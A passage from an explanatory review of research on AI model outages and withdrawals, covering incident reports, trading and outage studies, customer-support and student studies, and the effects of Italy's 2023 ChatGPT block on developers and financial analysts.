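The working paper *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) studies such posts more systematically. It uses netnography, in which researchers observe and interpret an online community, to examine Reddit discussions of ChatGPT's December 2024 outage. Users responded with frustration, humour and anxiety, and coped in various ways. The paper concludes that dependence on AI combines emotional attachment, practical reliance and changes in how people think through a task. These are useful things to measure, but Reddit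 posts cannot show how common each is among ChatGPT's users, and the study has no comparison group of people who kept their access.

An outage may also have little visible effect on an institution. The University of Iowa's IT service said that an outage, which is undated, affected Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, but it reported no direct effects on campus users so far. It suggested trying again later or using other tools for critical tasks. Students who could not finish an essay may not have told the IT service, so its report is weak evidence that the outage did no harm on campus. The report does suggest that no essential university system failed.

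### Whether an outage has caused serious harm

An interruption could most easily injure someone in health care, and Accurx published a formal risk assessment of its April outage. The main danger it identified was that a clinician might rely on Scribe in a complex consultation, take no notes, and leave out a detail that later affected the patient's care. Accurx rated the clinical risk as moderate and reported no injury. It noted that clinicians saw an error message saying Scribe was not working, and that they are trained to keep their own notes. That training would protect patients less if clinicians lost the habit of taking notes.

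Even less information is available on how outages affect government. On 25 February 2026, errors in Claude Opus 4.6 affected Claude for Government and other products (Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026)). The government version failed to load for 32 minutes that day, according to IsDown (2026). Neither record describes what any agency was using Claude for, so the outage could have delayed anything from a routine summary to an urgent decision.

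The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents. Its entries on the Claude outage of 23 June 2026 (*Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services*) and the overlapping failures of 3 September (*Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*) both say that no physical harm had been reported. However, an AI system wrote both entries, and the second says companies had confirmed outages, including one of Gemini, although Google never acknowledged one.

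None of these incident reports or press accounts documents a death, an injury or a lasting financial loss. A large and sudden harm, such as a hospital having to turn patients away, would probably have reached the press, which covers even 20-minute outages of Claude. Smaller or slower harms could easily go unrecorded. A company writing an incident report can count failed requests but usually cannot see what its customers were trying to do. If a missing note leads to the wrong treatment three months later, people may not connect it with an outage. Manraj also describes employees who use AI without their employer's knowledge, and they have a reason not to report mistakes caused by an outage.

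Emotional harm is particularly hard to see in these records. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 in which companies changed or shut down AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. It compares the language of Reddit posts before and after these events, using other communities to account for broader trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several kinds of distress rose more when a change removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

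Companies made these changes deliberately, and many were permanent, so the results do not show that an outage of a few hours has the same effect. The study measured how communities wrote, not whether anyone became ill. It probably also overstates the effect of a typical change, because events that left users with access to their companion were included only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly. But it shows that losing a model can hurt people in ways that a count of failed requests would not measure. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction was about to end. Users get no such warning before an outage, but a company that halts a model deliberately can often provide one.

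## Statistical studies of outages: traders, support agents and students

Incident reports seldom record how much work people lost during an outage, but other records provide some evidence. Stock exchanges log the time of every trade, customer-service software logs every chat, and online courses log each answer a student submits. Researchers have matched these logs to the times of outages to estimate how people's behaviour changed when a model was unavailable.

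### How the studies work

Most of these studies compare an outcome during an outage with the usual outcome for the same firm or person at the same time of day. In its simplest form, the equation is

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + cₜ + β × Outageₜ + eᵢₜ

Y is the outcome for firm or person i in period t, such as the number of trades in one company's shares between 11:00 and 11:05. The term a is the usual level for that firm or person, c is the usual difference for that time of day, and e covers everything else that affects the outcome. Outage equals 1 while the model is down and 0 while it works. β is the average change the outage caused, provided e is no higher or lower during outages than at other times.

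*Beyond Code* (2025) argues that a sudden loss of access gives a more precise estimate of a model's effect than the gradual spread of a new tool does. Early adopters may differ from others in skill, motivation or the demands of their work, and researchers cannot easily separate those differences from the model's effect. An outage takes the model away from early and late adopters alike.

Outages caused by heavy demand break the condition on e. Suppose that traders normally make 100 trades in five minutes and that losing ChatGPT would remove six of them. Important news then adds ten trades and sends so many people to ChatGPT that it fails. A researcher would count 104 trades and wrongly conclude that losing ChatGPT made people trade more. Not every overload has this effect. In November 2023, OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) attributed the outages to traffic that resembled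 a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a service with requests. Such an attack has little to do with what traders or students are doing. More recent outages may be less useful to researchers, because Claude's disruptions in early 2026 clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models, according to ICTbusiness.

Partial outages make the estimate too small. If a fault locks out half of a model's users, β will be roughly half its value in a full outage. Researchers often rely on OpenAI's own labels to avoid this, but the labels are imprecise. OpenAI's *Outage on multiple models* (2023) is labeled a "full outage", although in one of its notices OpenAI described ChatGPT as degraded and API traffic as returning to normal.

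Rival services can distort the estimate in either direction. If users switch to Claude when ChatGPT fails, β is too small, but if Claude fails at the same time, β measures the loss of both. For example, ChatGPT had a major outage on the morning of 8 November 2023, and PYMNTS mentioned a CNBC report of trouble at Claude that day.

A study also needs many outages, not just many observations. An outage affects thousands of stocks at once, and so does an interest-rate announcement or a quiet afternoon. If the market happened to be calm during a few of the outages, adding more stocks would make the estimate more precise but would not separate the effect of the outages from that calm.

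### How much traders did without ChatGPT

The best-known study of this kind is *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025). It covers eight major ChatGPT outages that overlapped US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours and averaged roughly two hours, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Cheng, Lin and Zhao searched the news for other services that had failed at the same times and might have affected trading.

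Trading volume fell during the outages. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, put the fall at roughly 6% of average volume, while Chong put it at roughly 10%. Both were writing about the same paper for the university where its authors had worked. Volume fell only after about 30 minutes, so part of the difference might come from how each figure treats the start of an outage. If volume falls by an average of 6% over a two-hour outage but does not change in the first half-hour, the average fall over the remaining 90 minutes is 8%.

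The delay is evidence of how investors were using ChatGPT. A program that placed orders through the model would have stopped trading immediately, while a person who used it to read a company's results would finish acting on the last answer and then have less to act on. Errors in the official start times probably do not explain the delay, because status pages tend to announce outages late, which would make the delay look shorter than it was.

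The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage. This supports the same reading, since investors would most want a model to summarise fresh news. The fall was also larger for companies with more "transient" institutional owners, the professional investors who trade often and hold shares briefly. Lin told Chong that automated processing through the API may particularly benefit institutions, which have the staff and systems to use it.

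Lin also compared the result with earlier research on power cuts, which had found that share turnover fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. Trading fell by a similar amount when ChatGPT was down. Since the power cut reached so few customers, it evidently disrupted each affected person far more than the loss of ChatGPT did.

Other studies have used outages to check results first obtained in another way. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research on retail investors, private individuals who trade with their own money. Soon after ChatGPT's release, their trades began to follow the sentiment that an AI model extracted from company information. That link fell away during outages, so an unrelated change in late 2022 is less likely to have caused it. *Generative AI and Asset Management* also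 used outages to test whether AI had raised the returns of hedge funds that relied on it. The outages supported the conclusion that it had, but other kinds of fund gained nothing significant from adopting AI.

These studies differ on who depended on ChatGPT most. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found larger effects among professionals, while research at WashU Olin suggests that the tool helped small investors catch up. Both findings could be true, because professionals could lose more trading volume in an outage even if small investors had gained more from the tool relative to what they had before.

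### Small investors in five-minute windows

He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied more outages over a longer period. The sample contains 21 outages that OpenAI classed as full and that overlapped US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. Each lasted between 16 and 390 minutes within those hours, and together they lasted 2,120 minutes. For each five-minute period in an outage, He compared each stock with the same stock at the same clock time on the five previous trading days, leaving out any earlier period in which ChatGPT had also failed. The final data cover 2,340 stocks and about 1.56 million stock-periods.

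Exchanges do not record whether a trade came from a private individual, so He inferred this from the price. US brokers often fill small investors' orders away from the public exchanges at a fraction of a cent better than the best public price, and He counted trades with that pattern as retail. He also adjusted for company size, recent returns, volatility and the number of analysts following each company.

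| Outcome | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Price impact of trades | −15% |
| Quoted spread | −2.5% |
| Effective spread | −4.4% |
| Volatility within five minutes | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared across an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared across the market | −27.5% |

The spread is the gap between the buying and selling prices of a share, and price impact is how far a trade moves the price. Both are trading costs, so by these measures trading became cheaper while ChatGPT was down. Prices also moved less, especially in movements shared by many stocks.

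Several checks support the finding that trading fell. In OpenAI's reports, He found causes for 11 of the 21 outages, including software bugs, database trouble and a power failure at a data centre, and none had any plausible link to the stock market. The estimate barely changed when He excluded days with company news, four outages that coincided with scheduled economic announcements, or the three shortest outages.

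A placebo test, which treats the day before each outage as if the outage had happened then, gives a less reassuring result. It should find no effect, and its estimates were not statistically significant, but both were negative. Their t-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) were −1.34 for volume and −1.64 for the number of trades, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages. Researchers usually treat values beyond about 2 in either direction as significant. Small investors may therefore have been trading somewhat less than usual before ChatGPT failed, and the real and placebo results differ less than the words "significant" and "insignificant" suggest.

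The choice of comparison days may also have affected the results. One of the 21 outages was on 20 March 2023, when OpenAI took ChatGPT offline itself. He compared that afternoon with the previous week, excluding 15 March. Silicon Valley Bank had failed on 10 March, and the week that followed was one of the most turbulent of the year for US shares. Almost any later day would have looked calm by comparison, whether or not ChatGPT was working. This outage accounts for about 9% of the outage minutes in the sample, so it cannot explain all the results, but it could have enlarged the fall in market-wide volatility. Dropping it, or adding comparison days after each outage, would be a useful check.

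Some of the outages were also only partial. The sample includes one on 31 August 2023, and IsDown's *Degraded performance on ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces a notice from that day in which OpenAI said that "some users" could not load old conversations or start new ones. If that was the same incident, many people could still have used ChatGPT. Treating partial outages as full ones would make He's estimates too small.

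### Whether markets work better with the models

Cheng and colleagues also found that price impact and the variance of returns fell during outages. An earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), also reported that spreads narrowed. The two studies agree on these points but draw almost opposite conclusions.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the changes as signs of less informed trading. Dealers lose money when they trade with someone who knows more than they do, so they widen the spread to protect themselves. If outages leave fewer well-informed traders in the market, dealers need less protection, so spreads narrow. Cheaper trading would then be a sign that prices reflected less information. The paper also reports that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues,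 2025) found a similar pattern in usage data, where heavier AI use accompanied more informed trading and higher trading costs.

He instead attributes the changes to herding. In his account, millions of people ask one model about the same shares, receive similar answers and make the same mistakes at the same time. These shared mistakes move prices because they don't cancel out as independent mistakes largely do, and an investor cannot avoid the resulting risk by holding many different shares.

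Shares in the same industry moved together less closely during outages. The strongest common movement among companies in one industry explained 20.8% of the variation in their five-minute returns at normal times and 14.1% during outages. At normal times, heavy selling by small investors was followed by a further fall in the price over the next 15 minutes and then a recovery over three to five days, which suggests that the sellers had overreacted. This pattern was weaker during outages. Outages made less difference for companies with a lot of recent news, where ChatGPT would probably give different users more varied answers. The study found no similar reversal in price after heavy buying.

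He attributes the narrower spreads to small investors' usual habit of trading against recent price moves, buying after a fall and selling after a rise, which makes it easier for others to trade. This habit was more than five times as strong during outages. That is a surprisingly large change, since only some small investors can have been using ChatGPT at any moment.

If ChatGPT made people trade in the same direction, retail orders should be more lopsided when it works than when it fails. The study found no significant difference, which does not fit the herding account well. The balance between buying and selling did swing more during outages. This is consistent with greater disagreement, but is weaker evidence of herding than lopsided orders would have been.

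A calm market could also produce many of these results. When little is happening, prices move less, shares move together less, spreads narrow and small investors trade less. The results therefore don't independently confirm the herding account, and they all depend on the outages falling on otherwise ordinary days. The same applies to the short-run results of Cheng and colleagues, who had only eight outages.

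*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* could reconcile the two interpretations. In its model, language models make trading better informed but also make traders' errors more alike, so markets first improve and then get worse as more traders use these models. The study found that prices took longer to absorb information during ChatGPT outages. It then used each stock's response to outages to measure how much its investors relied on ChatGPT. Prices of the more exposed stocks became more efficient after ChatGPT's launch, but the gain peaked around mid-October 2023, about ten and a half months after the launch. All the outages Cheng and colleagues studied came before that peak, while He's data run to the end of 2024. Cheng made a similar point to Lee, saying the benefit he had found came from a fairly small number of people using ChatGPT to trade.

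The harm from herding would also depend on how many different models investors use. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave the same news headlines to models from six providers, which often disagreed about whether the news was good for a share. Shares on which the models disagreed more had lower returns over the following weeks. During ChatGPT outages, this disagreement predicted returns 67% less strongly, which suggests that investors had been acting on the models' conflicting answers. If investors use different models, they may disagree more with each other, and ChatGPT could no longer coordinate them in the way He describes.

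A March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic can test this more directly because it covers several providers. The paper, which LeCompte summarises in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, examines outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. The researchers selected outages that coincided with company news and lasted beyond the close of trading, then measured how each share's daily return responded to the news. They separated severe outages at one provider from simultaneous outages at several. If investors simply switch models, a failure at one provider should have little effect, and failures at several should have more. Daily returns are a coarser measure than five-minute trades, but they can show whether prices had absorbed the news by the next day.

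Neither reading suggests that the stock market needed ChatGPT to function. Even by the larger estimate, about 90% of trading continued, and the cost of trading fell. Cheng told Lee that fears of one tool's failure shutting down the market were "unwarranted", because large institutions have several models to choose from. That argument is weaker for 2023, when institutions apparently reduced their trading more than small investors did.

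The studies also don't establish whether people abandoned trades or postponed them. If an investor waited for ChatGPT to return and bought the same shares an hour later, these data would still show a fall in trading.

### Support agents who kept some of their speed

A fall in activity during an outage shows that people were using a model, but not whether they had learned anything from it that they could use when it was unavailable. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used outages to study that question among customer-support agents.

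"Generative AI at Work" studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat. An AI assistant read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. With the assistant, agents solved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. If agents were only passing on better answers than they could have written themselves, the gain should disappear when the suggestions stop, but some of it should remain if they learned from the suggestions.

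The assistant sometimes failed for anything from a few minutes to several hours, and agents had to work without its suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents still handled chats faster during these failures than they had before they were given the assistant. The improvement was larger among agents who had used the assistant for longer, and it was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions closely.

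This is the best evidence from any outage that people can keep part of what they gain from a model, but it is fairly narrow. The outages were rare, and the test measured speed rather than whether the customer's problem was solved. Agents also get faster with ordinary practice, so the result depends on how well the researchers accounted for time in the job. Comparing agents who followed the suggestions with those who ignored them helps rule out practice as the explanation, because both groups had the assistant available for the same amount of time. However, the agents who followed the suggestions may also learn quickly from any source.

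How the assistant worked probably matters a great deal. Agents read every suggestion, decided whether to send it and saw how the customer responded, much as a trainee would beside an experienced colleague. A product such as Intercom's Fin resolves the whole conversation itself, and staff may never see it. Staff would then have little opportunity to learn from the model, and their skills could decline if they handled only the unusual cases it passed on. The study also tested agents after interruptions of hours, and their skills may not last through months without suggestions.

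### Students who copied less and later did better

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) studied 113 graduate students at a Dutch university who took one of two programming courses in spring 2023. Every week they had three days to solve a set of programming questions online. They could submit answers as often as they liked and saw their grade immediately.

Nobody recorded which students used ChatGPT, so the researchers had the version of the model available at the time answer each question 50 times. They then scored each student's final answer from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the closest of the 50. The average score was 0.42. A high score makes copying more likely but doesn't prove it, because short programs that solve the same problem tend to look alike.

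Comparing students who copy a lot with students who copy little would not show what copying does to learning, because those who copy may already be weaker, busier or less interested. The researchers addressed this with an instrument, something that changes how much students use ChatGPT but affects their grades in no other way. If ChatGPT fails on a Tuesday evening, students working then will copy less than those who work on Wednesday, but the two groups are otherwise much the same. Any later difference between their grades should come from the difference in copying.

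With one instrument and one outcome, the calculation is a simple division:

effect of copying on grades = (change in grades per hour of outage) ÷ (change in copying per hour of outage)

If an hour of outage reduced copying by a tenth of an answer and raised later grades by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, each copied answer would lower later grades by 0.006 ÷ 0.1, or 0.06. Lehmann and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation that compares each student and each question with their own averages. As their instrument, they used the number of seconds of ChatGPT outage between a student's first and last submission for a question, together with the total for all earlier questions.

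They estimated that submitting one answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's grade on each later question, also by 0.06. Without using outages as an instrument, they estimated a loss of only 0.02, and copying appeared to raise the grade on the current question by 0.18. That gain was no longer statistically significant once they used outages to isolate the effect.

The division works only if outages measurably change copying, since dividing by a number close to zero gives unreliable results. Researchers judge this with an F-statistic from the first stage, in which outages predict copying, and often look for a value above 10. Here it was 13.91 for copying on the current question but only 5.60 for copying on all earlier questions, the measure behind the main result. There is evidence that outages changed earlier copying (p = 0.002), but they are a somewhat weak instrument for it. Weak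 instruments tend to pull an estimate towards the one obtained without them, so this problem alone would not be expected to triple the effect from 0.02 to 0.06, though it does make the exact size uncertain.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe if taken literally, though its direction is more credible. If two students' answers differ in similarity to ChatGPT's by 0.1 on each of 30 questions, the difference adds up to three whole answers, which implies a gap of 0.18 in their grades on the next question. Although the difference in copying is modest, that gap is about as large as the standard deviation of all grades in the data (0.19).

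A student's exposure to an outage also depends partly on how long they spend on a question. Someone who struggles for five hours is more likely to encounter an outage than someone who finishes in five minutes. The researchers adjusted for the time taken, which helps if the adjustment has the right form. Their measure also misses students who depended on ChatGPT so heavily that they submitted nothing until it returned. If such a student then pasted in one correct answer, there was no time between their first and last submission, so they count as having had no outage.

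During outages, students lost access to explanations as well as ready-made answers. The same paper's laboratory data suggest that explanations help students learn, so losing them may have lowered later grades and offset part of the benefit of copying less. The harm from copying could therefore be larger than estimated.

In two laboratory experiments from the same paper, students who had ChatGPT during a 45-minute Python lesson, but not in the test that followed, improved about as much overall as those who never had it. Students asked for a solution in 42% of their messages when the researchers blocked copying and pasting, and in 64% when they allowed it.

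The students' results seem to conflict with the support agents', since the agents apparently learned from a model and the students learned less because of it. The agents had to read and judge each suggestion while a customer waited, but a student could paste in an answer without understanding it. How well people manage during an outage may therefore depend on how they used the model before it. A short outage may even have helped students who were copying.

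### Why an average understates the effect on heavy users

The trading studies estimate the average effect over everyone in the market, including people who have never opened ChatGPT. To see what this implies for those who were using it, write the measured fall as

measured fall = s × f × (1 − r) × d

where s is the share of trading by people who would have used the model at that time, f is the fraction of them who lost access, r is the fraction of those who found an equally good substitute, and d is the fall in trading by someone who lost the model and had no substitute.

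The fall in retail trading that He measured is 5.6%. If users accounted for 40% of retail trading, all lost access and none had a substitute, they cut their trading by 14% on average. If they accounted for 10%, the cut was 56%. If they accounted for 10% but only 70% of them lost access, and a fifth of those switched to another model, the people left without a model accounted for just 5.6% of retail trading (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.056), so they must have stopped trading altogether. The measured fall could therefore reflect a small cut by many people or a complete stop by a few.

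He cites surveys in which more than 40% of retail investors said they used generative AI for investment decisions. The surveys don't show how much these investors depend on it, because someone who consults ChatGPT once a month counts as a user but would probably not notice a two-hour outage. Records of individual accounts would help, but He had none. The results of the study of support agents are more useful for judging dependence, partly because it could separate people by how long and how closely they had used the assistant.

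Even among users, d is an average, so a modest value can hide large losses for a few. A hospital or trading firm that has built its daily work around a model may lose far more than a typical user, and that harm could matter more than the average when deciding whether to halt the model.

### The missing study of coding agents

Most of these data are old by the standards of AI. The support agents worked with their assistant in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students and the investors in the study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao used the ChatGPT of 2023, and He's sample ends in 2024. All of this came before programmers widely adopted coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. The data of Lu, Xu and Vulicevic continue into late 2025 but concern share prices. No published study appears to have used an outage to measure how losing coding agents affects software teams.

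Recent research on coding agents has measured the effects of adoption rather than outages. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimates that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%. If that pattern also holds in reverse, an outage that halved commits might reduce finished software by much less than half.

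*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026 with colleagues who used neither. The adopters completed more code changes, and the gain persisted through late April. This is evidence that the tools were useful for months, but the loss from removing a tool may differ from the gain from adopting it. Engineers who have reorganised their work around an agent could do worse without it than before they adopted it, or better if they have learned from it.

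Ordinary experiments on this question have become difficult to run. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, reports that a follow-up ran into trouble because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even as paid members of a comparison group. METR (2026) also described problems with which tasks people chose to include, and suggested shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. The refusals are a sign of dependence but don't measure it, because a programmer may turn down work without AI when it is merely tedious and not impossible.

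The frequent Claude failures of early 2026 may be the best opportunity to fill this gap, because nobody can opt out of an outage. At a company like Microsoft, a researcher could compare engineers who relied on Claude Code during an outage with colleagues who relied on another tool. The researcher would need to exclude failures caused by surges in demand, and to know which engineers could switch to a second agent or reach Claude through another host. The Microsoft study's measure, completed changes per engineer per day, would be too coarse because an engineer who loses an hour in the morning can still finish the same change by evening.

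## Longer withdrawals: Italy's block of ChatGPT and a four-day diary study

Outages of large assistants usually end within hours, so the closest evidence on longer absences comes from two deliberate interruptions. People in Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and in a more recent study, ten frequent users in South Korea gave up language models for four working days.

### How the Italian block began and ended

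On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The lawyers Liguori and Foco write that the authority opened an urgent investigation after the breach and found, among other failings, that OpenAI was not giving people the required information about its use of their data. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

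OpenAI, rather than the Garante, blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. When the Garante announced the order on 31 March, Associated Press (2023) reported that it was unclear how Italy would block the service nationwide. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023). Visitors with Italian IP addresses, which show roughly where a connection comes from, then saw a notice, quoted by the professional association ISACA, that OpenAI had disabled ChatGPT in Italy at the Garante's request. The model kept running for users elsewhere, and GitHub Copilot, which also used OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy.

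Within days Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, said he hoped Italian companies would get ChatGPT back as soon as possible. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the authority's conditions on 12 April, with a deadline of 30 April. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The company had added age checks, explained more clearly how it used people's data and, according to the broadcaster DW, given users some rights to opt out. The authority continued its investigation.

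The block has some advantages over an outage as a natural experiment. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) points out that no press report had predicted it and that the regulator was acting on privacy grounds, not in response to ChatGPT's economic effects. Heavy demand did not cause the block either. The main drawback is that it happened only once, so a researcher can easily mistake the effects of some other event in Italy that April for effects of the block. People also widely expected ChatGPT to return, although at first nobody knew when.

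### What happened to software developers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated the block's effect before it had ended. They followed 8,193 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Their main measure was whether a developer published a release, a version of a program ready for others to install. To isolate the effect of the block, they subtracted the change in the other two countries from the change in Italy.

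On 3 and 4 April, the first two working days of the block, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation became less likely to publish a release. Their daily chance fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to developers in the other countries, or roughly half the average of about 2.4%. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant difference over the next three working days in the data.

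Releases are rare, so the estimated fall of half amounts to about 23 fewer releases over two days among the roughly 960 Italian developers with an affiliation in the sample. Their total activity did not fall significantly, and developers without an affiliation showed no effect. The fall in releases was the only one of the 16 estimates in the main comparison that was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one such result in every 20.

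Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study of more than 36,000 developers. They added Spain to the comparison countries and compared the four working days from 3 April with the same weekdays a week earlier. This time they found no significant change in overall output, but developers closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. The chance of closing one on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%.

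Less experienced developers apparently did slightly better without ChatGPT. The share who were active on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain peaked after two days and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting these developers' time. They cite research in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say that ChatGPT may simply have distracted the developers.

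*Beyond Code* covers a much longer period, following 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, the four weeks of the block and four weeks afterwards. It measures output as the total number of projects started, commits made and changes proposed to shared projects. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the block, then returned to about its earlier level. Output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of developers, while more experienced developers showed no significant change. Italian developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though this result was only marginally significant.

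| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | *Beyond Code* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the block covered | First two working days, then three more | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Main outcome | Any release that day | Any productive activity that day | Number of actions per week |
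| Overall result | Releases down about 50% for two days | No significant change | Output down 6.4% |
| Least experienced group | Not the main comparison | Slightly more active | Output down 15.2% |

### Why the estimates differ

*Beyond Code* attributes the disagreement to time. Software work goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so a four-day study may miss much of the effect. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest weekly fall in *Beyond Code*, 7.9%, came in the first week of the block, and the 2024 study found no overall change that early in a withdrawal.

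The choice of outcome measure may explain more. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, while *Beyond Code* counted how much they did. A drop from ten commits a day to five would halve the second measure but leave the first unchanged. The count also gives the busiest developers more weight. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions, so this probably isn't the full explanation either.

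The comparison groups matter because the block began in the week before Easter, when people in different countries take different days off. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis on the week before Easter 2022 to check for a holiday effect and found no similar pattern. They also dropped each comparison country in turn, which made little difference to their results. *Beyond Code* adjusts for public holidays and compares Italian developers with French and Portuguese developers who had similar profiles and past activity.

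The studies also define experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky split their sample at the median, so the "less experienced" half includes people who had used GitHub for six years. *Beyond Code* counts only the newest quarter as novices. Beginners could have lost output while people with a few years' experience gained some, but *Beyond Code* found no gain in its middle group.

*Beyond Code* is the better guide to the effects of losing ChatGPT for weeks, because it is the only one of these studies that covers the whole block. All of them average over developers who used ChatGPT and developers who didn't, as the trading studies do with investors, so the loss to actual users was probably larger than the averages. They also cover only public projects, and a programmer's paid work is often private.

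### Getting around the block

Anyone in Italy could get past a location-based block by appearing to be in another country. A virtual private network (VPN) does this by sending a user's traffic through a computer in that country. Tor, a free network that hides users' locations, has a similar effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs jumped by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the block, then fell back towards normal over the next three days. Use of Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to detect and block, was about 9% higher over the week, but ordinary Tor use barely changed. They had no daily figures for VPN use, and people who searched for VPNs did not necessarily use one.

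The first version of the paper suggested that developers had published fewer releases because they were busy finding a way around the block. If so, output recovered because developers had regained access to ChatGPT, and the recovery is little evidence of how well they could work without it. A VPN would not have restored access if OpenAI had stopped the model everywhere.

*Beyond Code* tries to rule out distortion from VPNs by looking at only the first week of the block, when it assumes few people had one, and finds similar effects. This assumption is doubtful because search interest in VPNs was highest at the start. Still, people getting around the block would reduce its measured effect, which makes the 6.4% more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate.

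Getting around the block was probably easiest for people working on their own computers. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. The release figures are consistent with this, though the evidence is thin, as releases fell only among developers who listed an organisation.

There were few legal substitutes for ChatGPT during the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, but *Beyond Code* dates Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. Copilot was available, but users had to pay for it, and at the time it could only complete code. To test whether developers switched to Copilot, *Beyond Code* compared projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. The paper treats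 these declines as similar and concludes that few people switched. Switching would produce a gap in this direction, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the gap is real.

### Financial analysts and investors

The block's effect on office work is clearer among financial analysts, because researchers can compare people who follow the same company. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firm. Any news about the firm reached both groups, but only the analysts in Italy lost ChatGPT. The team's earlier working paper identified analysts' locations from the country codes of their office phone numbers.

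The analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block. The fall was larger among those with a technical background and those whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text. Forecasts also became less accurate, and analysts relied more on industry-wide information. AI-detection software found less AI-generated text in their reports. Such software makes mistakes, but this is useful evidence that the block reduced AI use, which the studies of developers could not observe.

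Bid–ask spreads widened for Italian shares. According to Bertomeu and colleagues, they widened most for companies with few institutional investors, few analysts and few foreign investors. The researchers argue that small local investors found it harder to gather information without ChatGPT, while foreign investors still had it.

In the United States, spreads narrowed during ChatGPT outages of a few hours. One possible reason for the difference is that an outage takes ChatGPT away from every trader, whereas the Italian block took it only from some. That could have widened the gap between well-informed and poorly informed traders, which tends to widen spreads. But this explanation does not neatly fit the finding that the spread grew less at companies with more foreign investors, who could still use ChatGPT. Another possible reason is that a month is long enough for missing analysis to matter.

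The working paper reports a much larger effect on share prices. Italian companies whose work was more exposed to ChatGPT lost about 9% of their value relative to similar European companies during the block. Four weeks without ChatGPT cannot plausibly explain a loss that large, because a month's profit is only about 0.7% of a company's value if investors discount its future profits at 8% a year. Investors may instead have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI. Bertomeu and colleagues consider this possibility because the exposed companies' share prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. They found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole.

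### Four working days without a model

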